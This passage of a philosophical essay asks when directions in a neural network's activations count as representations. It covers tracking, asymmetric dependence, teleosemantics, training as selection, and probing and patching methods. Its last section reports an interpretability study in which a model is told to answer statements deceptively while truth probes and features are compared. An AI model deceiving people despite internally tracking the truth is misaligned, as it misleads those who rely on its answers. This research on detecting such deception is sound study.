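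His other objection does apply. Somebody who mistakes a fox for a dog the day after their lessons end would have made the same mistake the day before if they had seen a fox, so we could equally say that they had learned "dog or fox". The birthday message raises the same problem. If the training data contained calm messages like it and the direction fired on them, then the direction never carried the information that a message was angry, in Dretske's strict sense. If the data contained none, the direction would still have fired on one had it appeared, so "angry or in capitals" describes what it tracked in training just as well. Answering the objection by saying that a teacher was trying to teach "dog", or that training gave the direction the function of detecting anger, adds something to tracking.

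### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causes depend on which. Foxes can set off the "dog" state only because they look like dogs and dogs set it off. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still set it off if foxes stopped. On this theory, a state means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way around. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, when a dog salivates at a bell because the bell used to come with food, its salivation would mean food.

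This test is easier to apply to a network than to a brain, since a researcher can cut a connection and see what happens. Suppose the earlier layers combine capitals with other clues to anger, and the direction responds only to the combined result. If we cut the link between that result and the direction, neither anger nor capitals will activate it. If we cut only the input from capitals, angry messages will still activate it. The response to capitals therefore depends on the response to anger, but not the reverse, so the direction means anger and its response to the birthday message was a mistake. The researcher has to edit the connections directly rather than retrain the network, because retraining could change everything else as well.

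Some networks work differently. In Klein's mixed score, T + αN, capitals add to the score directly, and would still do so if we deleted T, the part that tracks anger. So on Fodor's theory the score doesn't mean "anger", however well it separates angry messages from calm ones. That may be right about the mixed score. But if many learned features mix their causes in this way, then on Fodor's theory they won't have the contents that researchers assign to them.

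Steering is a further difficulty for Fodor's account. Critics noted that an electrode could produce almost any brain state, whether or not dogs can produce it, so the electrode's ability to cause the state wouldn't depend on dogs. This is mostly a thought experiment for brains, but researchers routinely steer language models, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, which raises a direction's score without changing the text. Fodor could reply that only actual causes count, and that nobody has steered most directions. But then a direction that meant "anger" might lose its meaning the first time someone steered it.

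Fodor's theory also has trouble with near causes, such as the words that express anger. If people switched to completely different words, anger would no longer activate the direction, but the old words still would. The old words' effect on the direction therefore doesn't depend on anger's effect, so the theory implies that the direction represents the words. But there are many ways to write an angry message, and no single one on which the others depend, so the theory may not give the direction any meaning at all. Finally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the suspicion that the foxes' effect on the state depends on the dogs' effect only because the state already means "dog". If so, Fodor has assumed what he wanted to explain.

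### Restricting the candidates

The simplest reply is to exclude properties like "being one of the messages it fires on". Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory does this for natural kinds, which are categories found in nature, such as species and chemicals. On this theory, a term in someone's thought refers to the natural kind that sets it off in the highest proportion of encounters with it. If one kind sets the term off in four of six encounters and another in three of three, the term refers to the second kind, even though the first has set it off more often.

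Efficiency rules out some disjunctions. The rate for "angry, or calm and in capitals" is an average of the rates for its two halves, 90 out of 100 and 10 out of 40, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that Rupert needs the restriction to natural kinds to solve the disjunction problem. However, efficiency also favours very narrow categories. The direction fires on all ten calm messages that cause false alarms, so without some restriction "one of those ten messages" would have a higher rate than anger.

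A language model may have features for sarcasm, the past tense or the Golden Gate Bridge, none of which is a natural kind. The reply that works best in practice is to allow any human concept, as interpretability researchers in effect do when they label features with ordinary words and phrases. If the candidates are a list like the 171 emotion words, the 0.53 bits could easily be the highest score, in which case the direction represents anger and gets twenty messages wrong.

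But it also makes the content depend on the list. If somebody adds "frustration" and it scores 0.6, the direction represents frustration, although nothing in the network has changed. If the feature tracks something for which people have no word, as Cappelen and Dever think possible, anyone using the list will assign it the nearest human concept and count every difference as an error. Some near causes are also human concepts. For example, the sentence "I am furious" might activate the direction every time, while angry customers do so nine times out of ten. Rupert's theory faces a similar case, in which a child thinks of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig.

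So tracking can choose between candidates once we have a list, but it can't tell us what belongs on the list.

### When different models agree

Some researchers hope that agreement between models can do better. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, we might not have to choose the candidate concepts ourselves, because the structure of the world would determine them.

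The evidence comes from checking whether messages that get similar activations in one network also get similar activations in another. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even high similarity wouldn't settle what either network represents. They apply Fodor's problem to the comparison. Two networks might be just as similar if both respond to "anger or capitals" as if both respond to anger. If both fired on the same ten calm messages, these shared mistakes would count as agreement. Landau and Keren accept that models trained on large amounts of data may develop similar useful structures, but they deny that this shows the models are converging on reality.

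How much the models converge is also uncertain. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons larger networks can seem more alike by chance. The first is width, the number of values in an activation. With a fixed number of test items, some common measures give unrelated networks a similarity above zero, and it grows with width. The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky one.

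To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong text, and measured the similarity again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that chance alone would exceed no more than 5% of the time. They then rescaled the original score s as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14. When they reported the best match across layers, they also took the best match across layers in each shuffle, so that the threshold accounted for choosing the highest of several scores.

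Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Before the correction, linear CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, rose with the capability of the language model (a correlation of 0.86). Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. For another measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the correlation hardly changed, at about 0.85. So more capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. They say that this refines the Platonic hypothesis and doesn't refute it.

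Landau and Keren seem to go too far in taking the result as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. The correction removes similarity that would arise even if two networks had nothing in common, whereas the disjunction problem remains when they share a great deal.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be less impressive than it looks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that it reflects only coarse structure. As they added more items, they had to count proportionally more neighbours to keep the agreement from collapsing. Agreement improved with stronger language models but levelled off for recent ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the overall and neighbour measures compare different things, not just the same thing at different scales, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

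Comparing vision models with language models still helps somewhat with the distality problem. A vision model receives pixels and a language model receives tokens, so their responses have no immediate causes in common. If they group the same items together, the explanation probably lies in what the pictures and texts are about. The comparison helps much less with the disjunction problem, because the models could produce the same grouping whether both respond to anger or the vision model responds to bared teeth and the language model to insults.

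## Can training give a feature a function that it may fail to perform?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but whether a heart is defective depends on how well it pumps, so biologists say that its function is to pump blood. On the usual account, hearts have this function because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals still have hearts. The heart therefore has its function without anyone having intended it, and a heart that stops beating still has that function but fails to perform it.

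Teleosemantics explains content in the same way. It holds that a state represents what it is supposed to respond to or indicate, even if other things also set it off. Supporters usually take an item's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of edge-detecting neurons in the visual cortex, which natural selection kept because they responded to edges. These neurons can also respond to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there. On the teleosemantic view, the neurons still represent an edge, so their response to the drawing is an error. Someone who goes only by what the neurons track might instead say that they represent "an edge or a Kanizsa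 drawing".

If training can give part of a network a function, as natural selection gave the visual cortex its function, the direction in case E could have represented anger before anybody labelled it. Firing on "HAPPY BIRTHDAY TO YOUR TEAM" could then be a mistake, whatever the developers intended.

### Millikan and Neander

Supporters of teleosemantics can agree about a state's history and still disagree about its content. Toads have cells that fire when something small, dark and moving passes in front of them, and toads with these cells caught more flies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes the philosopher Karen Neander's view that the cells represent something small, dark and moving, because those are the properties they are supposed to respond to. On her view, the cells don't represent the fly as nutritious, because being nutritious has no effect on a toad's eye.

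Ruth Millikan, who set out an early version of teleosemantics in 1984, looked instead at the parts of the animal that use the signal. The toad's tongue and stomach do their jobs properly only if the moving thing is food, so on her approach the signal means roughly "food here". When a toad snaps at a scrap of black card dragged past it, Millikan would therefore count the signal as false, whereas Neander would count it as correct and the toad as unlucky.

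Neander and Millikan could also disagree about an anger direction. Suppose the direction fires when a customer is angry, and later layers use it to write an apology. In training, the apologies worked because nearly all the angry customers wanted one. Then a furious customer writes who wants a spare part and finds apologies insulting. On Neander's approach the direction is right, because it is supposed to respond to anger and the customer is angry, but on Millikan's it is wrong, because the later layers' apology works only if it would satisfy the customer.

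The contents that Neander's theory assigns are closer to the labels researchers get by looking at what activates a feature. To find the contents that Millikan's theory assigns, they would have to look at what the later layers do and when that helped in training. Her approach also removes some of the difficulty in case A, where the direction might mean "this person is angry" or "apologise now", because she thought that many simple signals both describe a situation and direct a response to it.

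### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from what a whole system achieves. It defines a task function as an outcome that the system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that has the right sort of history. For instance, the system may produce the outcome because natural selection favoured it or feedback reinforced it. Writing replies that satisfy customers might be a task function of a customer-service model.

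According to Shea, the system can perform the task by exploiting relations between its internal states and the world. One such relation is correlation, as when a direction's score rises with the customer's anger. Another is shared structure, as when the distances between points on a map match the distances between towns. A state represents a condition if its relation to that condition helps explain why the system succeeds. A direction may correlate with both anger and capital letters, but if the replies succeed because of its correlation with anger, the direction represents anger.

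Landau and Keren report that, on Shea's account, functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution. An engineer can therefore deliberately give a system a task function. That doesn't establish the intention view, because choosing what a system should achieve doesn't determine what each part of it represents. Suppose an engineer builds a network to calm angry customers and names one of its units "sarcasm". If the network succeeds because that unit correlates with anger, the unit represents anger despite its name.

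### What gradient descent keeps

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, gradient descent changes every weight w a little:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w says how fast the loss L would rise if w increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. After T batches the weight is

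w_T = w₀ − η Σ ∂L_t/∂w,

with each derivative taken at the value the weight had at that step. Real training methods vary the size of the step, but the idea is the same. The final weight is a random starting value plus all the corrections that the loss called for along the way. So part of the explanation of why the weight has its present value is what it did, or would have done, to the loss.

Consider the direction that fires on 90 of 100 angry messages and 10 of 100 calm ones. Suppose the company's replies to angry messages begin with "Sorry", and the direction raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.2 to 0.5 when it fires. On each of those 90 messages, the loss falls by 0.92, from 1.61 to 0.69. The replies to the 10 calm messages begin with "Thanks", and the direction lowers the probability of that word from 0.6 to 0.5, which raises the loss by 0.18 per message. In total, the direction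 reduces the loss by about 82 on the angry messages and increases it by about 1.8 on the calm ones.

Gradient descent will tend to keep this direction because of the angry messages and despite the calm ones. Firing on the ten calm messages did nothing to make training keep the direction, so we can call those ten responses errors. This gives us a reason to reject the narrow disjunction "angry, or one of those ten calm messages", which scored higher than anger on mutual information.

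Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy teleosemantic theories. Weights that reduce the loss persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards a lower loss. But they don't think this difference matters, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

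That seems right about randomness, but natural selection also keeps variants that have already done well, while a derivative gives only the effect of a slight change. A weight that has just moved for the first time has no past successes. This is probably not a serious problem for a direction that has lasted through thousands of batches, since gradient descent would have weakened it if that had lowered the loss. It also doesn't matter much that training alters one network while natural selection works on a population. Learning in a single brain also alters one system, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept selection-like learning in an individual as a source of functions.

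### Does predicting text select for tracking the world?

The example assumed that the direction survived training because it tracked customers' anger, but the loss compares the model's predictions only with tokens, not with anything about the customers. Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry about earlier AI systems in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. If someone tried to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, every entry would lead to more Chinese words, and it is hard to see how any of them could come to be about rain or dogs. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the point about language models with an imagined octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate them, though it has never seen the objects they write about.

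*The Vector Grounding Problem* (journal version, 2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote its training data. Most of us know of enriched uranium only from other people, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that our thoughts still refer to it.

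The selection condition is much harder to meet. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" say that training selects only for predicting the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to do this, since a model would predict a physics textbook better with some grasp of physics. Biology supports their reply. The toad's cells evolved because they helped toads reproduce, but nobody thinks the cells represent offspring. So even if training selects only for predicting text, the states that help with prediction need not all represent text.

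Coelho Mollo and Millière add an argument from efficiency. People can describe the same situation in many ways. Suppose 1,000 phrases express anger, and anger changes the odds of 50 later words. A network that linked each phrase to each word separately would need 50,000 connections, but one that linked them all through a single anger direction would need only 1,050. Training therefore favours states that track the situation described, however it is worded.

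Their main evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that probes could then read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. The training data had left out a quarter of the possible games, and the model did equally well on those. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that particular directions in the activations encode a square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that editing them changes the predicted moves accordingly. This fits the idea that training selects features for their usefulness, because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is, so "mine" is more useful to the model than "black".

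But Othello is an unusually favourable case. A complete list of moves fixes the position of every piece, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list. Because the two always vary together, the result doesn't show which of them the state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière also note that a game has fixed pieces and strict rules, while ordinary text has few of either. They expect prediction alone to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

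Anger and angry-sounding text do not always occur together, as when a furious customer stays polite throughout or a contented novelist writes a rant. The next words will usually be polite in the first case and abusive in the second, so the model will have a lower loss on both if the direction responds to how angry the text sounds rather than to real anger. The reasoning that classed the ten false alarms as errors therefore counts against the claim that the direction's function is to track real anger.

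The result changes if the polite customer closes their account two messages later, because a model that had detected the hidden anger would have predicted this better. So training on prediction selects for tracking facts about the world to the extent that they affect later text. This selection is probably strong for facts like the capital of France and weak for feelings that nobody ever expresses.

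### Fine-tuning and the people who judge it

After chatbots have learned to predict text, they go through further training. This includes preference tuning, in which people compare two replies and training makes the model more likely to give the one they preferred. Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on this stage. They imagine judges who choose replies only for their accuracy. A state that helps the model answer "Canberra" instead of "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia then survives training because Canberra is the capital. The argument works even if the model sometimes makes things up, because its states may still have the function of carrying information about the world and fail to perform it on those occasions.

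*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees, arguing that features in models trained only on prediction represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If all the judges share a popular mistake about history, they will prefer replies that repeat it. A state that tracks what the judges believe will therefore earn a better score than one that tracks the facts wherever the two differ.

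A supporter of the Canberra argument could reply that children learn history from teachers who are sometimes wrong, yet their thoughts are still about history, not their teachers' opinions. This shows that people can learn from fallible teachers and still have thoughts about the world, but not that selection alone produces such thoughts, since a child who repeats the teacher's mistake is also marked correct. The argument is stronger when the judges look things up, because their preferences, and therefore the state's success, then depend on the facts. But we could still describe the state as tracking either the judgement or the fact behind it, which is the old difficulty about near and distant causes.

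In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots whose training combines vision, language and action. Training keeps some of a robot's internal states because they help it choose actions that bring about a particular outcome in the world, such as picking up a cup. Whether the robot has picked up the cup doesn't depend on what anyone believes about cups. A model that learns to write programs by being rewarded when they pass a test is a partial example, though the reward is for passing the test rather than for writing a correct program.

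A commenter on the post, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a fine-tuned model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that might hold an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune the controller's internal states for success too. The two may not differ in kind. A supporter of teleosemantics can accept that some state of the controller represents the oven's temperature, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content doesn't amount to having a mind or understanding language.

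### Functions that change

Fine-tuning can also give an existing feature a new function. Suppose a bank takes the customer-service model and trains it to spot fraudsters who pretend to be furious so that staff will skip the security checks. The direction that used to make the model apologize now makes it ask extra questions. The original training preserved the direction because customers were angry, while fine-tuning preserves it because some of them are faking. If a direction's content depends on its whole history, it is unclear what this one represents now.

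Biologists face the same problem with organs whose use has changed, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that an organ's function depends on recent selection. On that view, the direction's function is now to detect displays of anger, sincere or not. There may be no exact training step at which the content changed, just as there was no first generation in which feathers were for flying.

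When fine-tuning leaves a direction unchanged, it is harder to say whether the direction has a function. The new data may have favoured keeping it or may have had nothing to do with it. Developers often use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight that keeps its size over a long run must be helping to lower the loss. Over a short run, a weight could keep nearly all its size while doing nothing useful, and a theory that assigns functions based on recent selection would have little basis for assigning one.

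### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This duplicate, Swampman, would walk and talk as the person did. But his brain states have no history of selection, so on the classical versions of teleosemantics they represent nothing. Many people find this hard to believe of someone who appears to speak meaningfully.

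Unlike Swampman, a copy of a trained network can inherit functions from the original, as a new heart inherits the function of pumping. A company that offers a chatbot may run many copies of the same weights, and most of those copies were never trained themselves. But each copy has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because they reduced the loss during training.

A network could in principle get the same weights as a trained network by chance. If each weight is a 16-bit number, the probability of matching even a tiny network of 1,000 weights at random is 1 in 2^16,000, so nobody will ever see one. The case is still awkward for the theory that features get their functions from training, because every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both networks. Saying that only the trained network's anger direction is a representation would not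 change any prediction about what either network does next.

As Landau and Keren describe it, Shea replies to Davidson that Swampman has no settled contents at first but can acquire them as he learns from feedback. This reply helps less with a network, which doesn't learn from feedback once its weights are frozen. If nobody fine-tuned the accidental network, it could answer customers for years without acquiring any content through learning. Shea could say that people gave it a function by keeping it in service because it worked, but then its function would depend partly on what they wanted it for.

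Supporters of teleosemantics can accept that a direction has no function in a network that got its weights by accident, even if it correlates with anger as it does in a trained network. We don't say that a pebble shaped exactly like a key has the function of opening a door, even if it fits the lock. History matters because training explains why the direction correlates with anger in the trained network, while in the accidental network the correlation is a coincidence.

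### By-products

A heart makes noise when it pumps, but evolution didn't select it for the noise. Networks have by-products too. A direction's activation may rise with a customer's anger only because it responds to long messages, and angry customers tend to write more. If the model uses the direction to set the length of its reply, then training kept it because of its connection with message length. The direction therefore doesn't represent anger, even if it tracks anger well.

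The direction in case C tracks anger, but the model's reply doesn't depend on it. If it never affected the output, it never affected the loss, so tracking anger can't be the reason it exists. On most versions of teleosemantics it therefore doesn't represent anger, unless the model relied on it earlier in training. Networks do sometimes stop relying on parts they once used. Nanda and colleagues trained a model to do modular addition, in which, as on a clock, ten plus four is two. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the model first memorised answers, then learned a general method that maps the numbers onto a circle, and afterwards removed the parts that had done the memorising. For a while, it presumably still contained those parts even though they no longer helped.

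A researcher can't easily tell a function from a by-product by looking only at the finished weights. It would help to have copies of the model saved at different stages of training, or to remove the direction and see which training examples have a higher loss. Without such a test, it is easy to make up a story about why training kept a feature, and critics of evolutionary psychology have long complained about such stories.

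### How designers' intentions return

Developers choose the loss, the data and the instructions for human assessors, so what they want affects which functions a network acquires. Cappelen and Dever point out that with different training data, the program behind SmartCredit could have become a detector of political affiliation or of people's favourite films. But on the selection account, these choices matter only through their effects. If the assessors who rated SmartCredit's training cases marked down reliable borrowers from certain districts, training rewarded the network for doing the same, even if the bank only wanted to know who would repay.

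*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) gives intentions a larger role. It proposes "deployment functions", which come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot has the function of answering them, whatever task it was originally trained on. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how the concrete did what the Romans wanted.

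The paper's main argument is that interpretability researchers usually want to know how a model performs the task we use it for now, and its training history may be a poor guide to that. A real advantage of basing content on current use is that the bank's fraud detector would have a content that fits its present job, and the accidental network would have contents as soon as somebody used it for a task. The drawback, which the intention view shares, is that identical copies of a network can have different contents when people use them for different purposes. The direction might represent "needs an apology" at a company that wants to calm angry customers, and "easy to provoke" at one that is looking for people to provoke.

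If a component gets its function by contributing to the system's purpose, one that has never contributed has no function to fail at. Deployment functions can therefore explain how a direction that usually helps might be wrong about one message, but not how a direction that never worked could be a failed anger detector. The selection account has the same limit, because training can't keep a direction for tracking anger if it has never tracked anger. If training kept the direction for detecting capitals, its function is to fire on capitals, so it doesn't count as a failed anger detector.

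## Does information that the model never uses count as a representation?

The direction in case C tracks a customer's anger as well as the direction in case A does, but removing it would not change the model's reply. On the tracking view both directions represent anger, while on most selection accounts only the one in case A does. To apply either verdict to a real network, researchers have to find out whether the model uses the information in a direction, which is difficult.

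### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns each of three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into an experiment. A component represents a property of the model's inputs if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the component can misrepresent the property. Harding presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. They apply relative to a particular task, such as answering customers.

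Suppose the earlier layers turn an input s into an activation h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. Let Z be the property in question, here whether the customer is angry. A probe g takes h(s) and returns a probability for each possible value of Z.

The activations carry information about Z if somebody can train a probe that predicts Z well on inputs outside its training set. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty H(Z | h), which gives a lower limit for the mutual information:

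I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

If half the messages are angry, the entropy of the anger label, H(Z), is 1 bit. If a probe predicts that label with an average loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about anger.

To test for use, the experimenter reduces this information and watches the output. Nobody knows how the later layers decode anger, so Harding lets a set of successful probes stand in for them, restricted to probes that decode the activation in a way the later layers plausibly could. An intervention a, which replaces h(s) with a(h(s)), meets the ablation condition if it makes all of these probes less certain:

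H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))).

For example, an anger probe might return 0.9 before the intervention and 0.5 after it. In practice, the experimenter trains several probes and treats them as a sample.

The same activation also carries information about politeness, message length and much else. An intervention that damaged this other information could change the reply even if the model never used anger. Harding therefore adds a control condition, which says that for every other property Y, the predictions of the probes for Y should hardly change:

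D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0.

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a politeness probe's output falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the divergence is about 0.002 bits. If it falls to 0.50, the divergence is about 0.28 bits, and the intervention has disturbed politeness as well as anger. Nobody can check every property, so Harding suggests checking those that appear in a plausible explanation of the model's behaviour.

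The model uses the information if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If removing information about grammatical number leaves both at 50%, the model was using that information. If the model now gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the prediction may be worse, but the model still predicts a singular verb, so the result is no evidence that it was using number.

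To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the activation so that the probes' predictions move towards the true answer, again without disturbing other properties. If the output then improves in the expected way, the activation had misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If moving the activation towards "noun" makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, that supports the explanation.

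The direction in case A passes all three tests. A probe can read anger from it, and when an engineer removes that information, the model apologises less often to angry customers but replies to calm customers as before. If the direction fires on "HAPPY BIRTHDAY TO YOUR TEAM" and the model apologises, lowering the direction's score should make the model say thank you instead.

Case C passes the information test just as easily, but removing the information doesn't change any replies. It therefore fails the misrepresentation test too, because correcting a score that doesn't affect the output can't improve the output. Even if the direction fires on the birthday message, Harding's test doesn't count this as a mistake. So the third criterion depends on the second, because a component can misrepresent something, in this sense, only if the model uses it.

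Harding's requirement that the output get worse is a problem when a model uses information badly. *Representation in large language models* describes somebody who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. This person is using the map but might do better without it. Similarly, if the company judged replies only by how little they cost, removing the anger information in case A would improve the model's performance, because the company would pay fewer refunds. In such cases, it would be better to ask whether the output changes in the expected way than whether it gets worse.

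### Early evidence that presence and use differ

Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished and researchers catalogued a great deal of information in model activations. The meaning of these results was less clear, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task largely by itself from any activations that distinguish the inputs.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task itself. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same throughout the data, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also gets 90% on the random labels, while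 a simpler probe gets 93% and 60%. The simpler probe is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech, because its selectivity is 33 points rather than 5.

Control tasks don't test whether a model uses information, but Harding finds a role for them in tests that do. The later layers of a model presumably don't identify nouns using a memorised list, so a probe that can memorise such a list is a poor stand-in for those layers.

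In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues asked whether models encode only what their task requires. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as tense couldn't help with the answer. Probes could still recover those properties. Much of the information came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model starts with for each word, which had been learned earlier from other text. In artificial tasks, probes recovered such properties well above chance even when they varied at random. Information can therefore be present without being needed, though a model might still use information it doesn't need.

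Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly in the same year with a method called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe, removed what it had found from the activations, and measured how the model's behaviour changed. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the removal step is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ,

which makes the score along ŵ zero for every input. A new probe may still find the property along some other direction, so the researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes fail. Deleting many directions could harm a model whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues compared the damage with that from deleting an equal number of random directions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarise the result: a probe's performance need not correlate with how important the property is for the task.

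Harding points out that this method can remove too little or too much. A non-linear probe may still recover the property afterwards, so the later layers might be able to recover it too. Because the directions for different properties overlap, removing one property can also damage others, which breaks the control condition.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers can also replace information instead of deleting it. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs and copy part of the activation from one run into the other. For example, copying the score along one direction from an angry message's run into a calm message's run might make the model apologise. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a direction can have this kind of effect even when the model doesn't use that direction to register the concept.

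Even in a network with three neurons, a neuron can track a concept without affecting the output. Let x be 1 for an angry message and 0 for a calm one. The neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x. The first neuron tracks anger but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it were active, but it is dormant, meaning that it stays at zero for every message, so the third alone determines the output.

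The direction halfway between the first two neurons is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Its score is 0 for a calm message and 1/√2 for an angry one. Copying the angry score into the calm run changes the activation from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0). The output is then 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, the same as for an angry message. So the direction tracks anger and patching it has the expected effect, although the network never uses it. It tracks anger because of the first neuron and changes the output because of the second, and in ordinary runs neither neuron affects the other.

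Deleting the direction is no more reliable. For an angry message, deletion changes (1, 0, 1) to (½, −½, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Again, the intervention gives the dormant neuron a value that it never normally has. Makelov and colleagues reported real examples of this problem in the language model GPT-2.

A search for directions with large effects is especially likely to find misleading ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) works out why for the case where the output depends on the activation through a single direction w. If m is the average change in the activation between calm and angry messages, then patching along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of roughly

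e(d) = (d · w)(d · m).

The first factor measures how much the output responds to movement along d, and the second measures how much the activation along d varies with anger. Choosing the direction of either m or w gives an effect of w · m, the same as changing the whole activation. Every direction strictly between them gives more. If m and w have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, each gives 0.5 and the direction halfway between them gives 0.75. Searching for the largest effect will therefore produce a mixture of the two, and patching that single direction will seem to do more than changing everything at once. A difference of averages, like the one Sofroniew and colleagues used to calculate their emotion vectors, avoids this because it returns the direction of m.

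### Readable but inactive directions

By 2026 researchers had many more ways to distinguish the information a probe detects from the information a model uses. Tiwari and colleagues gave factual statements to the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". An existing truth probe separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

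Next they deleted features, 16 at a time. Deleting features near the top of both rankings changed the model's answer on about 12% of statements, while deleting random features changed it on under 1%. Deleting the features most closely aligned with the probe changed the answer on about 6%, even though it moved the probe's score more than three times as far as deleting the features near the top of both rankings did.

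A likely reason is that alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is active. The probe's score is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ) over all features, where fᵢ is a feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction and w is the probe's direction. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 contributes nothing when its activation is 0, while one with an alignment of 0.2 contributes 2 when its activation is 10. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, deleting them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 18.1% for deleting the probe's whole direction.

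The model's answers partly depended on the paper's truth direction, so despite the paper's title, the direction isn't an example of case C. The features most closely aligned with the direction aren't necessarily the ones that give it its effect. The study covers mainly one model, one layer and one autoencoder. When the team ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.

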